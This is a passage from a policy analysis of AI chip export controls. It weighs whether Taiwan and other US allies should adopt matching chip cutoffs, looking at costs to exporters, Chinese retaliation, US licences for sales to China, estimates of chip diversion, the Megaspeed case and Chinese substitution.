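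Countries have more reason to avoid differences in a rule's structure than differences in its number. The UK's first entry missed the H800 because of its extra condition on link speed, not because of its number. A Taiwanese rule set at 21,000 would miss the H200, but one that applied only to large shipments would miss almost anything smuggled in small ones. Negotiators with limited time would do better to agree that the cutoff applies to each chip, that no second condition can take a powerful chip off the list, and that both countries measure TPP in the same way.

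## What does alignment cost an ally, and does it reduce diversion?

An ally that adopts the American cutoff may lose sales, adds paperwork for its exporters and risks Chinese retaliation. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) already requires an American licence for most AI chips, so under a matching rule a company loses only the sales that American law would have allowed. A Taiwanese maker of H100 servers would lose almost no sales. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers stood to lose considerably more, because American law did not cover many of their machines when their governments agreed to restrict them.

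### Sales to China

| Company | China's approximate share of revenue | What a matching AI chip cutoff would add |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | 11% in 2024 | Almost nothing, since chips above the cutoff already need an American licence |
| ASML (Netherlands) | 36% in 2024 | Nothing, since it sells machines |
| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | More than 40% in the year to March 2025 | Nothing, since it sells machines |

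ASML had expected China to account for about 20 per cent of its sales in 2025, but the share stayed near a third. Chinese chipmakers kept buying machines below the cutoffs, so the restrictions cost ASML less than its forecasts implied.

South Korean companies are exposed differently, through their plants in China. Samsung makes a large part of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a large part of its ordinary DRAM in Wuxi. Both plants need American tools and spare parts. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the standing authorisations that let the two companies import them, and it later moved the companies to yearly approvals. The companies faced these restrictions even though South Korea had adopted no new rule to align with the United States.

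Taiwan is unusually well placed to give up Chinese orders. The share of its exports going to China and Hong Kong fell from about 44 per cent in 2020 to roughly 27 per cent in 2025. *Taiwan erwartet durch KI-Boom stärkstes Wachstum seit fast 50 Jahren* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the government expects the economy to grow by 13.28 per cent in 2026. Export orders in October reached almost $124 billion, 78.3 per cent more than a year earlier, and orders from the United States grew fastest, by 96.3 per cent. A server maker with demand growing this fast can quickly replace a lost Chinese customer.

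This could change if American demand cools, which an economist quoted by Wagner thinks may happen in the first half of 2027. Taiwan's statistics office lists American export controls among the risks to next year's growth. If orders fall, companies will care more about the Chinese business they cannot take, and the ministry will find it harder to publish a cutoff than it would have in 2026.

### Paperwork for server makers

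Listed goods need a Taiwanese permit for every destination, so most permits for AI servers would cover shipments to American cloud companies, where the risk of diversion is low. At 5 per cent interest, a week's delay on a $300,000 server would cost about $290 in financing, or 0.1 per cent of its value, though a customer with an empty data centre would lose more. Taiwan can limit the burden by issuing permits that cover repeated shipments, which it already offers to exporters with certified compliance programmes.

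American law would require most of the compliance work even without a Taiwanese rule. Server makers now have to find out who rents computing power from their customers, and Holland & Knight advises companies throughout the supply chain to prepare for enforcement inquiries. Taiwan's ministry has said it will hold briefings on the American rules and help companies comply, according to 聯合新聞網. Companies could reuse much of the information they gather for the American rules in a Taiwanese permit application.

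Foxconn can spread the cost of a compliance department over thousands of servers a month. A trader who ships ten servers a year needs much the same knowledge, and smugglers tend to use exporters of this kind. A permit requirement would therefore be hardest on the companies where it is most likely to be useful.

### Retaliation that has happened

China has retaliated mostly by restricting minerals and components that other countries cannot easily replace. It accounts for 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of natural graphite and 36 per cent of mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), which cites American government estimates.

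| Start | Chinese measure | Who it affected | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | Buyers everywhere | The Dutch government had published its rule on chipmaking machines three days before Beijing's announcement |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | United States | BIS had widened its chip and equipment controls a day earlier |
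| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Buyers everywhere | American tariffs |
| July 2025 | Ban on dual-use exports to eight Taiwanese organisations, mostly in defence | Taiwan | Taiwan had put Huawei and SMIC on its blacklist about a month earlier |
| October 2025 | Ban on exports from the Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner | Carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America | The Dutch government had taken control of the company |

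Some of these measures had immediate effects. China exported about 5 tonnes of gallium and 8.6 tonnes of germanium in July 2023 but none of either in August, and shipments resumed only as officials began to grant licences. In May 2025 China's exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and several carmakers stopped production lines. Nexperia sends roughly 70 per cent of its European-made chips to China for packaging, so Honda had to cut output in North America within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025.

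It is hard to say how much of this punished allies for aligning with Washington. Beijing justified the 2023 licences on national security grounds and the Taiwanese listings by the organisations' support for independence. The Nexperia ban is the clearest case of Beijing responding to an ally's own decision. American pressure was part of the background, since Nexperia's Chinese parent was on the Entity List and American officials had raised the company's management with the Dutch government. But that dispute was over control of a company, and the Dutch machine restrictions had been in place for two years without a comparable Chinese response.

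By contrast, the rare-earth licences stopped factories even in countries that had done nothing to China, because Beijing applied them to every destination. A government that refuses to align can still suffer from a dispute between the United States and China.

China has since paused its ban on exporting critical minerals to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the pause now runs until 27 January 2027. Exporters still need the ordinary licence, and exports for American military use are still banned.

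Beijing also has a suspended measure that would affect allied chipmakers more directly. In October 2025 it announced that foreign manufacturers would need Chinese licences for goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chipmaking. The rule resembled the FDPR. Beijing suspended it the following month, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. If Beijing enforced the rule, TSMC and ASML would need permission from both Beijing and Washington for some of their business.

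### Threats and protests

On 17 June 2026, Chen Binhua, a spokesman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, responded to reports of Taiwan's plan. He said that criminalizing AI chip exports would suppress the island's semiconductor industry and speed up the loss of its advantage, according to Global Times' *DPP authorities’ judicial abuse to undermine cross-Straits AI industrial chains*. He accused Taiwan's government of relying on the United States to seek independence, and invited Taiwanese companies to invest on the mainland. He threatened no specific measure in the published remarks. Tom's Hardware expects the October plan to provoke Beijing, which also condemned the blacklisting of Huawei and SMIC (*Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*).

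China also objected when Japan added Chinese companies to its list of risky buyers in September 2025. Its commerce ministry demanded an immediate end to the practice but welcomed the removal of two other companies, according to BOL's *China acusa EUA de ampliar sanções e ameaçar cadeias globais* (2025).

Companies face a legal threat too. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry objected to American guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips and warned that any organisation or person helping to apply the guidance might break Chinese law, as SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports. A Taiwanese company with a factory in China could in principle have to break one government's rules to follow another's.

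The November 2026 rule on rented computing power drew a stronger response from China. On 17 November Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called it "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry objected to American interference in trade between Chinese companies and other countries, and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*.

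The United States did persist, and the rule took effect on 19 November. President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that day, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. Five days later Beijing extended its pause on the minerals ban. It had not carried out its threat by late November, probably to keep the trade truce. That truce expires on 10 January 2027, so Beijing's restraint is weak evidence of what it will do next year.

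### Sovereignty and consultation

American partners share Beijing's complaint about what Guo called long-arm jurisdiction, though they put it more politely. BIS decides which foreign sales need its permission and which countries are risky. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the November rule names five countries but does not set out the evidence on each. Singapore's government therefore cannot tell which of its failings, if any, put it on the list.

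Supporters of alignment can reply that a national rule gives some of this power back. Under a Taiwanese cutoff, Taiwan's officials decide whom to inspect and its courts decide who is guilty. This argument is stronger for the Netherlands, where ASML now applies to The Hague for export licences, than for Taiwan. The American licence requirement for AI chips would remain, so Taiwan would gain control over enforcement but not over the underlying decision.

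American rules also change with little warning, and allies may not know whom to ask about them. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule, so even allies in regular contact with BIS were talking to an agency that had not led the work. In VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy under President Biden, attributes the timing to a domestic controversy over Nvidia's links with a Singapore company.

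The risk of stockpiling justifies keeping a rule from the public, but Washington could brief allied governments in confidence. Allies can influence the November rule only through the public comment period, after their companies have started to comply.

US policy may also loosen or tighten. Trump suggested in November that the United States could sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA. The B300 is a Blackwell chip, so Taiwan could be jailing people for exporting it at about the time Washington begins to license it. Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, which makes new restrictions at least as plausible as looser ones.

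### Licences for China

The best-supported objection is that Washington approves sales of the goods it wants allies to block. Outsiders could not count the approvals until 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing data. BIS approved the sale of 879,868 chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had requested (Mathur 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*).

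The approved chips were H200s and AMD's MI325X. Each has at least the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, so the approvals came to at least 880,000 H100-equivalents on paper. The 74 servers in the Keelung case held about 2,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1/400 of what the United States was ready to license, and Taiwanese prosecutors are seeking five-year sentences in that case.

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists approvals for Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 per cent of the 879,000 chips. Chris McGuire, the former official who has argued for a strict cutoff, called that share "astonishing".

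Washington has two replies to the charge of inconsistency. First, few of these chips shipped. The data mark the orders as not shipped, a Commerce official said in July that deliveries had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. Second, a licence is a form of control. An approved sale, unlike a smuggled server, has a known buyer and a cap on volume. This second reply is fair, because a country can permit some sales of a dangerous product and still punish illegal ones.

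Licensing chip sales to China is less useful for limiting the country's total computing power, because a licensed H200 adds as much as a smuggled one. Allies can reasonably ask whether they are helping to track chips, which requires good records, or to keep them out of China, which requires refusing licenses.

### How many chips reach China?

No one has a count of diverted chips. The estimates are ranges produced by simulations based on indictments, journalism and online advertisements. The table gives three of them as set out in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. Chips are converted to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit arithmetic rate.

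| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The first comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, which searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 advertisements for controlled chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, those offering whole servers claimed an average of about 1,200 processors, and those offering cards claimed about 400. These figures implied that around 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. The researchers call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have been advertising the same servers, and some may have had none to sell.

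Epoch AI estimated the computing power smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up public allegations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for error, and scaled up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It then multiplied the number of dealers in China by what each probably sells, which gave 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of about 660,000, roughly a third of the computing power then in China.

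The first calculation depends heavily on the detection rate. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and investigators detected 80 per cent of all smuggling, the true total was about 163,000. It was 520,000 if they detected 25 per cent, Epoch AI's median estimate, and 1.3 million if they detected 10 per cent. Epoch AI based its 25 per cent partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

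Two unproven cases also make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. They are the American case against people associated with Super Micro, worth about 141,000 H100-equivalents if every server went to China, and Megaspeed, worth about 111,000. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of the alleged $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The three estimates are not independent either, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's dealer calculation uses the CNAS method, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

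Still, the lower end of Epoch AI's range is substantial, and other evidence supports a large trade. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites reporting by The Information on eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put them on other machines before inspections, so an inspector who checked only labels would miss the missing servers.

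Official figures give the number of cases, not the number of chips. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, over semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

Chinese companies may also get more computing power from rented data centres abroad than from smuggled chips. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips 7 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Epoch AI's figure of one-third covers only chips inside China at the end of 2025, not rentals, so both figures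 can be right. If the forecast is roughly correct, a cutoff enforced at Taiwan's ports would mainly affect the smuggled 7 per cent.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that American officials inspected in June 2025, began in 2023 as a spin-off from the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud company. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. The smuggling allegation is based on the difference of about 50,000.

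The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, the month of the inspection. But Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments for eight months, according to a New York Times report described in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission.

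The public evidence does not prove diversion. 聯合新聞網 reported in 2025 that American officials who visited a Speedmatrix data centre found some chips still in their boxes and suspected that they might go to China, but had no conclusive evidence. Nvidia said then that it had found no sign of diversion, and Megaspeed says it obeys American rules. Missing chips could also be in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, although 50,000 would be a large number to lose track of.

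In late November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List because of a "significant risk" of diversion. BIS did not claim that diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Alibaba, which owns one of the seven, called that company's listing a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

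McGuire argued that the listing had no effect because BIS had not attached the special version of the FDPR that it uses for some listed companies (HeadTopics, *US-Sanktionen*, 2026). That seems too strong, because the listing covers everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which already includes Nvidia processors made in Taiwan under the FDPR for AI chips. His point is stronger for less advanced foreign-made chips.

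A Taiwanese cutoff would probably not have stopped Megaspeed's purchases. It was a real company with data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and no government had blacklisted it, so a permit officer in Taipei would have seen a plausible buyer in a friendly country. But the permits would have given Taiwan a record of what it had shipped and to whom, which investigators could have compared with the machines on site much earlier.

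### Evidence from chipmaking equipment

Chipmaking equipment is the closest thing to a test of joint controls, because the United States acted alone from October 2022 until Japan and the Netherlands followed in mid-2023. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on China examined sales by the five largest toolmakers, which are ASML, Tokyo Electron and three American companies. Chinese companies spent $38 billion with the five in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022 and nearly 39 per cent of their combined sales. The committee also found that differences between the three countries' rules let the foreign toolmakers supply Chinese companies that the American ones could not.

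The second finding supports joint controls. The first is harder to interpret because sales rose after the allies had joined. Most of the machines were below the cutoffs, and Chinese buyers were stocking up in case the rules tightened. The committee wanted stricter controls. Its totals do not show what China would have bought under American rules alone.

The most advanced lithography machines are a clearer example. ASML is the only company that makes them, it has no licence to sell them to China, and China has none in commercial use. Chinese foundries have had to make AI chips with older machines, at greater cost and in small numbers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. This single case suggests that a control works well when there are very few suppliers and all of them take part, though officials have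 an interest in calling their policy effective.

Research on unilateral controls has mostly measured their cost to the country that imposes them. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, 2024) studied American companies whose sales to Chinese customers the government had restricted. The companies' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to the market, a combined loss of about $130 billion, and their profits and employment declined. These losses help explain why American companies want foreign rivals to face the same limits. The study does not show whether the Chinese customers ended up with less technology.

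Research on sanctions is divided over whether cooperation among countries makes them more effective. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) judged about a third of 174 cases at least partly successful and found that cooperation did not raise the rate. *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) used a larger set of cases and found that joint sanctions succeeded more often. Neither result applies directly to export controls, because both studies measured whether the target changed its policy, and an export control can succeed without that if the goods do not arrive.

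### What is still unmeasured

Allied cutoffs for AI chips are too new to evaluate. The EU's first is a year old, and Taiwan has none. Few of the world's AI chips pass through the EU, so even several years of European data would be of little use for predicting the effect of a rule in Taiwan.

A before-and-after comparison in Taiwan would also be hard to interpret. If the ministry publishes a cutoff in 2027, prosecutions will probably rise because there is a new offence to charge, whether smuggling grows or shrinks. American policy will be changing at the same time, and smugglers may move to another port. Bureaucracy Times similarly criticises the November rule for giving no clear measure of success.

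Prices in China would be a more useful guide than arrests to whether Taiwan's rule reduces diversion. Epoch AI puts resale prices for smuggled hardware at about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If the rule made smuggling harder, that premium should rise, as long as demand and the supply of legal chips stayed about the same. Researchers could start collecting prices before the rule exists, as a baseline.

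### Do tighter controls speed up Chinese substitution?

One argument against the restrictions is that each one gives Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese hardware, which funds the industry that will eventually replace American and Taiwanese suppliers. Investors seemed to believe some of this when BIS announced its rule in November. Shares in SMIC, the Chinese foundry, rose by as much as 9 per cent, while the AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by 6.5 and 6.8 per cent, according to The Business Times. The falls also imply that investors expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers in the short term.

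The evidence of substitution is better for equipment. Revenue at Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024 to about 30 billion yuan. The controls explain only part of this growth, because Chinese chipmakers were building many new factories in those years and Beijing was already subsidising domestic suppliers. But chipmakers that fear losing their American or Japanese suppliers have a reason to try local ones.

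AI chips are harder to replace. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies unstable, poorly documented software and the cost of making chips in volume without the best machines as two bottlenecks. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for several years where they can get them. Extra demand would matter more to Huawei if Chinese foundries could produce more of its chips. Huawei would then need developers willing to rewrite their programs for those chips, and a shortage of Nvidia hardware would give them a reason to do so.

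Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 and H200 weakens the argument further, because Beijing was building up domestic suppliers without waiting for a ban.

Chen's warning that Taiwan would lose its industrial advantage is weakest against a Taiwanese cutoff that matches the American one, because such a cutoff would push Chinese companies towards Huawei only to the extent that it stopped smuggling. The warning applies better to wider controls, for instance on older chips or ordinary components, where Chinese factories can already make a substitute and Taiwanese companies still have legal sales to lose.
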